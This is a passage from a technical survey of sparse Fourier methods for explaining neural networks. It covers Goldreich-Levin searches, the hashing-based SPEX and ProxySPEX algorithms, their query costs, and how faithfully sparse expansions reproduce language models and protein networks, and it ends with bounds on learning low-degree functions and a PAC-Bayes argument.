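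The whole search takes at most $8n/\gamma^2$ weight estimates. (*Quantum boolean functions* (2008) gives twice this number for a quantum version that splits each group into four.) But the estimates have to be very accurate. For $n = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, an error of at most 0.0025 takes about 5 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The sampled inputs don't depend on $U$, so one batch can serve all the groups at the same step. Even so, the 100 steps take about a billion queries. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) gives a still higher bound for a standard implementation, of order $n/\gamma^6$ times a logarithm. These are worst-case bounds, but they are high enough to make the search impractical for finding coefficients of 0.1 in a large language model.

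The search tolerates independent random errors with mean zero in the outputs, because they cancel in the average of $f(y,z)f(y',z)$. *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022) similarly uses the fact that a function with a large coefficient still has one after noise corrupts the queries.

### Group searches on neural networks

The search takes much less computation when one coefficient dominates. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) applied the search to the three blocks of TurboAE, a neural network that encodes messages, to find the largest coefficient in each. The tests used between 10 and 800 queries. The estimates converged quickly for one block, probably because its function is a parity, which leaves only one group at each step.

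In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) adapted the search to work inside a network. The function they analyze is the part of the network between one layer and one output, and its inputs are that layer's neurons, each recorded as −1 or +1. They set the function to zero on every combination of neuron states absent from the data, because most combinations never occur in practice.

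Different parities can have duplicate coefficients when the neurons take only some of the possible combinations of states. In an example from Activation Spectroscopy, five neurons take only four combinations. In all four, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_1x_2$ equal the output, and $x_5$ is +1. Eight of the 32 coefficients then have the same size and the rest are zero. One of the eight belongs to $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$, although $x_3$ alone predicts the output. Activation Spectroscopy therefore adds a neuron to a set only if the neuron is nearly uncorrelated with every parity of the neurons already in it.

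Reing and colleagues argue that the usual sampling guarantees still hold, because one can sample uniformly from the data and rescale. This is true for a single coefficient, but estimating a group's weight requires pairs of data points that agree on all the inputs the search hasn't reached yet. Such pairs may be rare in a wide layer, in which case the search can't distinguish the groups in its early steps.

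Pavlov also tested a method labelled "Goldreich-Levin" on functions of 16 bits. It did worse than simple averaging, with 47% accuracy on majority against 72%. This result is no evidence against the group search, because the method did not use the group search, which Pavlov leaves to future work. The printed formula multiplies each sample by a random parity. Averaging over all parities cancels the contribution of every 16-bit input except one, so every computed coefficient has absolute value $2^{-16}$.

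### Hashing and shifts

Sparse transforms avoid the search by sampling the function on a small, structured set of input vectors. For example, Gorji and colleagues' regulariser HashWH starts with every variable at +1, flips every combination of $b$ sets of variables, and computes the sum of the coefficients in each of $2^b$ groups, or bins. Recovering the individual coefficients also requires identifying which coefficient each bin holds.

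Write the $b$ sets as rows of $n$ bits, and let $h(S)$ be the string of $b$ bits whose $r$-th bit is 1 if $S$ shares an odd number of inputs with row $r$. The fast transform of the $2^b$ outputs then gives, for each bin $j$,

$$U(j) = \sum_{S:\,h(S)=j} \hat f(S).$$

For example, let $n = 4$ and $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with rows (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,0,1). With no flips, the output is 5. Flipping inputs 1 and 4 gives −1, flipping 2 and 4 gives 1, and flipping both rows, which leaves input 4 unchanged, gives −5. The transform of these four values is

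$$U(0,0)=0,\quad U(1,0)=3,\quad U(0,1)=2,\quad U(1,1)=0 .$$

The two terms are in different bins, but each bin could hold any of four sets. The 3 in bin (1,0) could belong to {1}, {1,3}, {2,4} or {2,3,4}.

Shifts settle the question. Flipping input $i$ in all four queries changes the sign of every term that contains $x_i$ and leaves the others alone. Repeating the transform for each of these shifts gives:

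| Bin | No shift | Flip 1 | Flip 2 | Flip 3 | Flip 4 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | {1} |
| (0,1) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | {2,3} |

If $f$ also contained $2x_1x_3$, that term would fall into bin (1,0) as well. The bin's value would be 5, and flipping input 3 would change it to 1. A change in absolute value means the bin holds more than one term.

The example uses 20 queries (12 distinct), although the full table has only 16 entries. The savings appear when $n$ is large. With 100 inputs and 256 bins, the same procedure takes $256 \times 101 = 25{,}856$ queries instead of $2^{100}$.

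### SPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) applies this idea to masking functions, where a "flip" switches a word between kept and masked. Kang and colleagues built it on a 2014 sparse transform by Li and colleagues, which failed on all of their problems in its original form. Their earlier algorithm for finding AND terms also failed in practice, because the AND expansion amplifies noise.

SPEX hashes the function with three independent random matrices instead of one. If there are 100 large coefficients and each hash has 256 bins, a given large coefficient has about a 68% chance of having a bin to itself in each hash, and only about a 3% chance of sharing its bin with another large coefficient in all three.

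SPEX also uses fewer shifts. Flipping one input at a time takes 100 shifts for 100 inputs, which is more than necessary if the sets are small. There are 79 million sets of up to five inputs, so 27 signs could in principle distinguish them. SPEX comes close to this minimum with a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message so that a decoder can repair up to $t$ wrong bits.

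Here, the message is the set $S$, written as $n$ bits. Each check bit is the parity of some of these message bits. A shift that flips the corresponding inputs reveals this check bit, because the bin's sign changes if $S$ contains an odd number of them. SPEX therefore observes the check bits but none of the message bits. It fills in zeros for the whole message and lets the decoder treat the members of $S$ as errors. Decoding succeeds if

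$$|S| + (\text{number of wrong signs}) \le t .$$

With $t = 5$, SPEX can identify a pair of inputs even if three signs are wrong, but it can identify a set of five only if every sign is right. A refinement called Chase decoding also tries flipping the least certain signs, those where the bin's value is close to zero.

Wrong signs come mainly from the many small coefficients in the same bin. Suppose the output has variance 1 and small coefficients account for 20% of it. With 256 bins, they add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.2/256} = 0.028$ to each bin. If the noise is Gaussian, a coefficient of 0.05 then has the wrong sign in about 4% of the shifts, or 1.5 out of 40 on average. SPEX would usually identify a pair with this coefficient, but it would usually miss a set of five without Chase decoding.

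The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Query the model at every point of all three hashes, with every shift, and transform the outputs.
2. Try to decode each bin. Accept a set only if it belongs in that bin and its pattern of signs has a correlation above 0.9 with the bin's values.
3. Estimate the coefficient by correcting the signs and averaging over the shifts. If several hashes have produced the same set, combine their estimates.
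4. Subtract the term from its bin in all three hashes, and try to decode those bins again.
5. Stop when no bin produces a new term.

Kang and colleagues call this message passing because estimates go back and forth between bins and coefficients. The subtraction resolves collisions. If {1} and {1,3} share a bin in one hash but {1,3} is alone in another, SPEX finds {1,3} in the second hash and subtracts it from the shared bin, which leaves {1} alone there.

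### How many queries SPEX needs

With $C$ hashes, $2^b$ points per hash and $p$ shifts in addition to the unshifted sample, SPEX makes $C\,2^b(p+1)$ queries. A BCH code that corrects $t$ errors needs about $t\log_2 n$ check bits, so the total is roughly

$$C\,2^b\,t\log_2 n .$$

For $n = 100$, $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, this is $3 \times 256 \times 5 \times 6.64$, or about 25,500.

The actual number is higher, because the length of a BCH code has to be one less than a power of 2. At length 127, a code that corrects five errors has room for only 92 inputs. For 100 inputs, SPEX therefore uses a code of length 255 with 40 check bits and makes $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ queries, the number Kang and colleagues list. The count grows slowly with the number of inputs, to 43,008 for 1,000 inputs. Choosing $b = 4$ instead of 8 reduces the count by a factor of 16 but leaves only 16 bins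 per hash, so more terms collide.

SPEX fixes all its queries in advance, so the model can process them in parallel. It has no proven guarantee. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work and warn that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold at equal accuracy by fitting a cheaper model first. ProxySPEX has four steps:

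1. Choose masks uniformly at random and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. This is a sum of many small decision trees, in which each new tree fits the errors that the previous ones have left.
3. Compute the exact Fourier expansion of the trees and keep the largest coefficients. In the tests, about 200 were enough.
4. Optionally, refit the coefficients of these terms to the recorded outputs by regression. ProxySPEX keeps the new values only if they lower the error in cross-validation.

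The third step uses an algorithm from Gorji and colleagues' work on SHAP values, and it needs no further queries to the model. Suppose a tree first tests $x_i$ and then follows the subtree $L$ if $x_i = +1$ or $R$ if $x_i = -1$. The tree computes

$$\frac{1+x_i}{2}\,L + \frac{1-x_i}{2}\,R = \frac{L+R}{2} + x_i\,\frac{L-R}{2} .$$

The algorithm starts from the leaves and combines the expansions of the two subtrees in this way at every node. For example, if $L$ is the constant 4 and $R$ is $1+x_2$, the result is $2.5 + 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_1x_2$. The algorithm then adds the expansions of all the trees. A thousand trees of depth 3 have up to 64,000 coefficients, which is why the truncation matters.

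### Why trees suit hierarchical interactions

A tree grows greedily, choosing at each node the split that most reduces the squared error. With plenty of random data, splitting on $x_i$ reduces the error by the square of $x_i$'s linear coefficient among the inputs that reach the node. For $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, only $x_1$ has a nonzero linear coefficient at the root. Where $x_1 = +1$, the function becomes $1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$, so $x_2$ now has one, and after splitting on $x_2$ so does $x_3$. This staircase structure helps gradient descent in a similar way. For $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, no first split reduces the error, and a tree can find the term only if it splits on two of the three inputs by chance.

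ProxySPEX relies on a pattern in which, when a high-degree term has a large coefficient, some of its smaller subsets do too. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 examples each from film-review classification and image captioning. For each of the largest terms, they removed one input at a time and checked whether the remaining set was also among the largest terms. On average, more than 80% of the remaining sets were.

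The figure overstates the hierarchy somewhat. A linear term counts as fully hierarchical whenever the constant is on the list, so if 70 of the top 100 terms are linear, the average is at least 70% regardless of the interactions. Butler and colleagues also took the terms from SPEX, which identifies small sets more easily than large ones. But they also found substantial hierarchy under a stricter measure that requires every subset of a term to be on the list.

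There is also a mathematical reason to expect hierarchy in masking functions. An AND expands into parities, one for each subset of its words, whose coefficients all have the same magnitude. A sum of a few ANDs therefore has a hierarchical Fourier expansion unless the contributions of different ANDs cancel.

Butler and colleagues tested both cases on synthetic functions. For the first function, they drew ten random sets of five inputs and gave random coefficients to all their subsets, which makes about 300 terms. Boosted trees fitted this function far better than linear regression, random forests or small neural networks did. The second function had terms only for the ten sets themselves, and boosted trees fitted it poorly even though it had about a thirtieth as many terms. Hierarchy therefore mattered more than sparsity for the trees.

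### Which method to use

The table compares the methods for 100 inputs. None of them needs access to the network's weights.

| Method | Queries | Choice of inputs | Effect of noise in the outputs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transform | $2^{100}$ | All inputs | Averages out | None |
| LASSO up to degree 5 | Thousands | Random | Mostly averages out | Degree at most 5, and memory for 79 million columns |
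| Goldreich-Levin, $\gamma = 0.1$ | About a billion | Pairs that share some inputs | Averages out | Bounded outputs |
| SPEX, $b = 8$, $t = 5$ | 31,488 | Fixed by the hashes and the code | Uses up part of the error budget $t$ | Few large terms, each with at most about 5 inputs |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | Random | Mostly averages out, though trees can overfit | Hierarchical interactions |

For up to about 20 inputs, the full transform is often the best choice because it needs no assumptions. With 20 inputs, it takes about a million queries, which is practical for a small network but not for a large language model.

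Butler and colleagues chose the number of masks for ProxySPEX by a rule of thumb, using between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ by loose analogy with results on sparse regression. This number grows faster with $n$ than the number SPEX needs at a fixed $b$. At 1,000 inputs, the upper figure is about 80,000, nearly twice what SPEX needs. The roughly tenfold reduction in queries made the whole procedure only about three times faster for a small text classifier and five times faster for an image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

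Random inputs also make it possible to reuse existing data. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study which training images influence an image classifier's predictions. Each query required training a new classifier on a random half of the 50,000 images. They used 300,000 such results that other researchers had already published. SPEX could not have used these data because it needs the outputs for its own specific masks.

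The methods also differ in which functions they miss. ProxySPEX would probably miss an isolated parity of five inputs out of 100, while SPEX would find it if the signs had few enough errors. With $t = 5$, SPEX can't reliably identify a parity of ten inputs, because the ten inputs alone exceed the five errors it can correct. The Goldreich-Levin search finds a parity of any degree, including the parity of all 100 inputs, as long as its coefficient is large.

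## How accurately sparse expansions reproduce trained networks

The algorithms in the previous section return a list of terms for almost any network, whether or not its expansion is short. Comparing the resulting sum with the network's output on inputs the algorithm has not used shows how accurate the list is. In these tests, about a hundred terms reproduced 70% to 97% of the variance in a small text classifier's output. For a language model that answers questions about a text, similar lists usually reproduced only half to two thirds of the variance.

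### What faithfulness measures

The faithfulness of a surrogate $g$ is its R squared,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]} .$$

For a masking function $f$, the averages weight all $2^n$ masks equally. Kang and colleagues estimate them from 10,000 random masks per text, and Butler and colleagues use 1,000. Both then average $R^2$ over texts.

R squared falls as the total weight of the terms omitted from the surrogate grows, and errors in the remaining coefficients lower it further. A surrogate that always outputs the mean has an R squared of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative R squared. When Kang and colleagues used SHAP values as the coefficients of a linear surrogate, R squared fell to −17.3 on the longest film reviews. SHAP values have to add up correctly for the complete text, but they don't have to fit texts with half the words missing.

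R squared also depends on the output being approximated. For film reviews, Kang and colleagues used the classifier's logit for "positive". For question answering, they used a measure of how probable the model's original answer is once parts of the text are masked. A yes-or-no output would probably give a lower R squared, because taking the sign moves Fourier weight to higher degrees, as it does in random networks.

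### Whole networks with binary features

Gorji and colleagues approximated two whole networks, with no masking. One was their 13-feature network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, which predicted the brightness of variants of a fluorescent protein, Entacmaea. The other had the same hidden layers and predicted the running time of a matrix multiplication program, SGEMM, from 14 settings that one-hot encoding turns into 40 binary features. They used a sparse transform that takes the number of terms $k$ as an input. In theory, its squared error is within a constant factor of the error of the best $k$ terms. (The printed formula compares the result with a function that already has only $k$ terms, which would make the error zero.)

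They measured R squared on uniformly random inputs and found that it increased with $k$. They concluded that sparse expansions approximate both networks well, but showed the values only in a graph. Their models for two other protein datasets, GB1 and avGFP, were ensembles of decision trees. These reached a perfect R squared at large $k$, but this isn't evidence about networks, because every tree has a finite expansion that the transform can recover.

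Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) report figures for networks on all four datasets in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*. They trained their own networks, fitted expansions with all terms up to degree 1 or 2, and measured R squared on the real data instead of random inputs.

| Dataset | Binary features | Highest degree | Terms allowed | Network's R squared on the measurements | Expansion's R squared on the network |
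|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | 2 | 92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| SGEMM | 40 | 2 | 821 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| GB1 | 80 | 2 | 3,241 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| avGFP | 233 | 1 | 234 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The Entacmaea dataset contains every possible input once, so its distribution is uniform. About 1% of the possible terms therefore reproduce 93% of this network's variance over the whole cube, which is the clearest result of this kind for a complete network. The result is also a little puzzling because, as described earlier, degrees 3 and 4 have about as much weight as degree 1 among the 100 largest terms in the measured data. Both findings can hold only if degree 2 has nearly all the weight, so the two groups may have prepared the brightness measurements differently.

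Ferrere and colleagues describe the fit as good on most of the datasets, but it leaves a third of the variance in GB1 unexplained. GB1 covers four sites in the protein, each with 20 possible amino acids. Terms up to degree 2 can express any effect of two sites together, so the missing third must come from three or four sites acting jointly, except for any part lost to the penalty in their regression. They tried no higher degrees, so it is unclear whether a few hundred terms of degree 3 and 4 would account for it.

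### One-hot features and impossible inputs

Gorji et al. and Ferrere et al. measured R squared for SGEMM on almost entirely different inputs. The dataset has 241,600 points, while 40 binary features allow about $10^{12}$ combinations, so only one uniformly random input in about 4.6 million is in the dataset. Almost all the others are impossible combinations of feature values.

The network was never trained on such inputs, so its outputs on them depend on how it extrapolates, which low-degree bias strongly influences. Either of the two measurements could therefore be larger than the other.

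One-hot encoding also makes degree ambiguous on valid inputs. Suppose a setting with three possible values is encoded as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with −1 for "on". Exactly one of them is −1 on every valid input, so $x_1x_2 = -x_3$, and what looks like an interaction between two features equals a linear term. On the full cube the two terms are orthogonal, so a sparse transform that samples the full cube would distinguish them.

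### Language models with masked text

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on masking functions for three tasks. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify 160 film reviews, 20 from each range of lengths, and masked single words. For the two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, they used a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100 examples from each, masking whole sentences in HotpotQA and single words in DROP. They expected the expansions to be sparse partly because of earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Tsui and Aghazadeh on interactions in protein language models.

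The table gives average R squared for SPEX and for two regressions, one with only linear terms and one that also includes all pairwise terms. SPEX made between 16,128 and 43,008 queries per text. The pairwise regression was feasible only for short texts.

| Task | Words or sentences | Terms SPEX found | Linear | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
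| | 16–31 | 209 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| | 32–63 | 150 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | 64–127 | 118 | 0.66 | | 0.87 |
| | 128–255 | 114 | 0.63 | | 0.82 |
| | 256–511 | 100 | 0.62 | | 0.76 |
| | 512–1,013 | 86 | 0.61 | | 0.73 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 96 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 79 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 73 | 0.53 | | 0.63 |
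| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | 64–127 | 56 | 0.30 | | 0.51 |
| | 128–255 | 59 | 0.43 | | 0.67 |
| | 256–511 | 57 | 0.44 | | 0.48 |
| | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.48 | | 0.55 |

The perfect score on the shortest reviews is not evidence of sparsity, because SPEX kept on average 37% of all possible terms for those reviews. For texts of up to 14 words, it also made more queries than there are masks, so the full transform would have needed fewer queries and been exact.

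The longest reviews provide much better evidence. For these reviews, a sparse expansion with 82 terms reproduced 71% of the variance, while a linear regression with more than 1,000 coefficients reproduced 59%. Most words in these reviews evidently have little effect on their own, and some combinations matter.

Kang and colleagues also report that only about $10^{-100}$ percent of the coefficients in the surrogates are non-zero. This percentage is so small mostly because the number of possible terms, $2^n$, is so large. For a text of several hundred words, any list of terms short enough to store would be a similarly tiny share of the possible terms, even if it fitted the model badly.

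As reviews get longer, SPEX finds fewer terms and its R squared falls. Each hash used 256 bins at every length, so part of the decline may come from noise in the bins, and a better search might find more terms in the same model. On HotpotQA, regressions that include every candidate term did slightly better than SPEX in two of the three groups where they were feasible. For inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, a regression with all pairs and triples reached an R squared of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

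The two question-answering tasks had lower values than the film reviews at almost every length. This comparison doesn't show whether the larger model caused the difference, because the task and the output also changed.

### The degree of the missing terms

With uniform masks and enough queries, the R squared of the linear regression is close to the share of the variance at degree 1. The increases in R squared from adding pairs, triples and so on then give the shares at the next degrees. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, about 75% of the variance is at degree 1, 18% at degree 2 and 5% at degree 3. For HotpotQA texts of 8 to 15 sentences, the shares at degrees 1 to 4 are about 38%, 25%, 14% and 7%, which leaves up to 16% for higher degrees. The question-answering function is still fairly low-degree, but a linear explanation would miss most of its variance.

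SPEX can't show that high-degree terms are rare, because its error budget of $t = 5$ excludes sets of more than five inputs. Kang and colleagues chose this budget because most of the terms they found had fewer than five inputs.

The variance that SPEX's surrogate leaves unexplained, 1 − R², is an upper limit on the variance of the terms SPEX missed. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, terms of degree 6 or more can therefore account for at most about 3% of the variance on average. For DROP texts of 256 to 511 words, the limit is 52%, which is too high to rule out much. The unexplained variance could come from thousands of tiny linear and pairwise terms, or from a few large terms of degree 10.

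If the function is low-degree but not sparse, more queries would gradually improve the fit. If it is sparse but has a higher degree, SPEX would need a larger $t$.

### Surrogates from fewer queries

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs and somewhat larger models. They used DistilBERT on reviews of 256 to 512 words, two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama on HotpotQA and DROP, and CLIP, which compares images with captions. On average, ProxySPEX's R squared was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear surrogate fitted with the LASSO. After a certain point, more queries hardly improved the linear surrogate but continued to improve ProxySPEX, as one would expect if interactions account for much of the remaining variance.

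Kang and colleagues found that SPEX often beat linear regression even with 16 times fewer queries than in the table above, but Butler and colleagues found that it matched the LASSO only at their largest query budgets. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Butler and colleagues used longer texts on average and different models for question answering.

In ProxySPEX, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the complete expansion of the fitted trees. This shows that the trees can be compressed, which is a weaker result than reproducing the network with 200 terms. For example, if the trees explain 70% of the network's variance, the 200 terms also explain about 70%.

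The hierarchy measurement described earlier, which averaged more than 80%, has a similar restriction. To illustrate the measure, suppose the four largest terms are the constant, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. Removing 3 from $\{1,3\}$ leaves $\{1\}$, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves $\{3\}$, which is not. So $\{1,3\}$ scores 1/2 and the other three terms score 1, for an average of 7/8.

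Butler and colleagues took at most 20 examples from each task and ran SPEX until its surrogate had an R squared above 0.9, so their result describes functions that a sparse expansion fits very well. Kang and colleagues' average R squared was 0.76 for reviews of 256 to 511 words and never above 0.67 for DROP. ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy, and it is not known whether the unexplained part of those functions is hierarchical.

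None of the language models in these accuracy tests has more than 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, but only to examine its answer to one puzzle.

### Accuracy near the complete input

A uniformly random mask removes about half the words in a text, and in long texts it almost never removes much less. For a 1,000-word text, it keeps 500 words on average, with a standard deviation of 16, and the chance that it keeps at least 600 is below one in a billion. R squared therefore measures the surrogate's accuracy on texts missing about half their words, although the surrogate is usually meant to explain the prediction for the complete text.

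A surrogate can have a high R squared and still have a large error on the complete text, as in the earlier case of a deleted AND of ten words. Let $z_1$ be +1 if the first word is kept and −1 if not, and suppose that a model outputs $z_1$, plus 4 if eight other words are all kept. Under uniform masks, $z_1$ has variance 1. The eight words are all kept in only one mask in 256, so the AND term adds a variance of only 0.06. A surrogate that outputs $z_1$ plus the mean of the AND term has an R squared of 0.94, but on the complete text it predicts about 1.02, while the true output is 5.

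Kang and colleagues' removal test does start from the complete text. It uses the surrogate to choose the $r$ inputs whose removal should change the output most, masks them, and measures the actual change in the model's output. On DROP and HotpotQA texts with 32 to 63 parts, masking the inputs chosen with SPEX changed the output more than masking those chosen with any other method. On film reviews, SPEX did about as well as methods that use all pairs. The test shows that the surrogate can identify influential inputs in nearly complete texts. It doesn't check the surrogate's predicted outputs for those texts, so a surrogate could do well on this test and still make errors like the one in the example.

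### Expansions for other distributions

One remedy is to measure the error on the inputs of interest, and to use an expansion that suits their distribution. Ferrere and colleagues construct one for any distribution in which every combination of the inputs has a positive probability. Let $p_S(x_S)$ be the probability of the values that $x$ takes on the inputs in $S$. In place of the parity $\chi_S$, they use

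$$\psi_S(x) = \frac{\chi_S(x)}{2^{|S|}\,p_S(x_S)} .$$

Under the uniform distribution, $p_S$ is $2^{-|S|}$ and $\psi_S$ is the ordinary parity.

Dividing by the probability makes each term orthogonal to every function of only some of its inputs. Let $h$ be such a function for the term with inputs $S$. In the average of $\psi_S h$, each combination of values has weight $p_S$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the uniform average of $\chi_S h$. This average is zero because flipping an input in $S$ that $h$ ignores changes the sign of $\chi_S$ but not the value of $h$. Each term therefore contains only what functions of fewer of its inputs cannot explain. Statisticians call an expansion with this property a Hoeffding decomposition.

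For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be equal 80% of the time, with +1 and −1 equally likely for each. Then $x_1x_2$ averages 0.6, so it is not orthogonal to the constant term. The new term $\psi_{\{1,2\}}$ is 0.625 when the inputs are equal and −2.5 when they differ, which averages to zero. But the linear terms are still $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose product averages 0.6, so terms for different inputs can remain correlated and Parseval's identity no longer holds. Dropping some terms then requires refitting the others by regression.

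Up to any given degree, the functions $\psi_S$ and the parities can express exactly the same functions, so a regression on ordinary parities, weighted by the real distribution, would reach the same R squared as one on the new basis. The advantage of the new basis is that its separate terms are easier to interpret. Either basis can need fewer terms than the other to reach a given accuracy.

With one-hot features, many combinations have probability zero, so the expansion is no longer unique. Ferrere and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the coefficients to select one solution, which they describe as a heuristic because no standard choice exists. The penalty does not in general preserve the separation between a term and its subsets, although they say it does. For example, if $x_2 = -x_1$ in every example and both values are equally likely, then $\psi_{\{1,2\}}$ is always −1/2, a constant.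 Their R squared values for SGEMM and GB1 are still meaningful because they depend only on the fitted sum, but the sizes of individual terms depend partly on the penalty.

Masks avoid this difficulty because the researcher chooses their distribution. If each word is kept independently with probability 0.9, every combination has a positive probability and the functions $\psi_S$ are all orthogonal, so Parseval's identity holds again once their different norms are accounted for. In the earlier example, the AND of eight words is active on 43% of these masks, compared with 0.4% of uniform masks. The surrogate's R squared falls from 0.94 under uniform masks to −0.60 under these. Measuring R squared at a few masking rates would therefore expose errors of this kind, though this requires some extra queries to the model.

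## What low degree and sparsity imply for generalisation

A network generalises if it predicts well on inputs outside its training set. Three different claims connect this with low-degree and sparse functions, and papers sometimes run them together:

- Low-degree or sparse targets take few examples to learn.
- Networks prefer such functions to others that fit the same data.
- A trained network that is close to such a function will do about as well on new examples as on its training set.

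None of these implies the others. Some algorithm may learn a target easily even if networks tend to learn a different function, and a network can be biased towards simple functions even if the target is not simple.

### How many examples a low-degree target takes

Suppose that $f$ has degree at most $d$ and values between −1 and 1, and that we know its output at $m$ uniformly random inputs. Linial, Mansour and Nisan's low-degree algorithm estimates each coefficient up to degree $d$ by averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over the examples. Each estimate has variance at most $1/m$. By Parseval's identity, the resulting sum has expected squared error at most $M/m$, where $M$ is the number of terms up to degree $d$. So $M/\varepsilon$ examples, which is of order $n^d$, are enough for an expected squared error of $\varepsilon$. For 100 inputs, degree 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1.7 million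 examples.

If most coefficients are close to zero, most of this error comes from estimating them. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, delete all the small estimates. They prove that

$$m \ge \frac{e^{C d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log d}}}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

examples are enough, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. For fixed $d$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the number grows only like $\log n$.

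The proof relies on the fact that a bounded low-degree function can't have many sizeable coefficients. For a linear function, we can choose the inputs so that every term has the same sign. The output then equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, up to sign, so this sum is at most 1, and at most $1/a$ coefficients can have size $a$ or more. The Bohnenblust–Hille inequality extends this to higher degrees:

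$$\Big(\sum_S |\hat f(S)|^{\frac{2d}{d+1}}\Big)^{\frac{d+1}{2d}} \le B_d ,$$

where $B_d$ does not depend on $n$. The number of inputs matters only because all $M$ estimates have to be accurate at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, $(2/b^2)\ln(2M/\delta)$ examples bring every estimate within $b$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$.

No algorithm can avoid the factor $\log n$. There are at least $(n/d)^d$ parities of degree $d$, and each output of −1 or +1 provides one bit, so telling them apart takes at least $d\log_2(n/d)$ examples. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is 16 examples. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2023) raises the lower bound to order $2^d\log n$. It also shows that learning such a function with no error takes $M$ queries, even if the learner can choose the inputs, so the saving depends on tolerating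 a small error.

The improvement matters only for large $n$. For degree 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the proof requires about 12 million examples times a logarithm, even if $B_3$ has its smallest possible value of 1. The original algorithm needs $2M/\varepsilon$ examples times the same logarithm, which is fewer until $n$ reaches about 150.

### What sparsity adds

Sparsity gives a much better bound at moderate $n$. Suppose that $k$ terms of degree at most $d$ carry all but $\eta$ of the Fourier weight. Estimate every coefficient to within $b$, and keep the estimates of absolute value at least $2b$. Each of the $k$ terms then contributes a squared error of at most $9b^2$, because a deleted coefficient is smaller than $3b$. For any other term that we keep, the true coefficient is at least $b$, so its squared error is no larger than its own weight. The total error is therefore at most $\eta +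 9kb^2$. Setting $9kb^2 = \varepsilon$ gives the bound of Eskenazis and colleagues,

$$m \ge \frac{18k}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2M}{\delta} .$$

For 200 terms, 100 inputs, degree 3, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee holds with about 570,000 examples, compared with 52 million without sparsity.

This bound also holds for functions that are only approximately sparse, since the missing weight $\eta$ adds to the error. The corresponding $\log n$ result, which assumes only low degree, is less robust. If a real-valued function has weight $t$ above degree $d$, the smallest error this result can guarantee is about $d^2\log d/\ln(1/t)$, times an unknown constant. If that constant were 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.5 at degree 3 would require $t$ below 3 billionths. The networks in the previous section had far more weight than that above degree 3.

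All these results assume uniformly random inputs and bound the number of examples, not the computing time. The algorithm still has to estimate all $M$ coefficients. Gradient descent may need many more examples than this algorithm, as it does for an isolated parity.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

To show that a preference for simple functions leads to generalisation, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, which starts by giving every function a probability before any data arrive. They use the probability $P(f)$ that a network with random weights computes $f$. Let $P(U)$ be the total probability of all functions that match every training label. If training picks one of these functions with probability proportional to $P(f)$, its expected error $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

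$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of the $m$ examples.

A function with an error above $\epsilon$ matches $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so the inaccurate functions that match all the labels have, on average, a total probability below $(1-\epsilon)^m$. If $P(U)$, the total probability of all functions that match the labels, is much larger than this, most of it must belong to accurate functions.

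If all labellings of the training set were equally likely, $P(U)$ would be $2^{-m}$ and the bound would be about 50%, no better than guessing. The deep erf networks described earlier are close to this case, since every odd yes-or-no function was equally likely for them.

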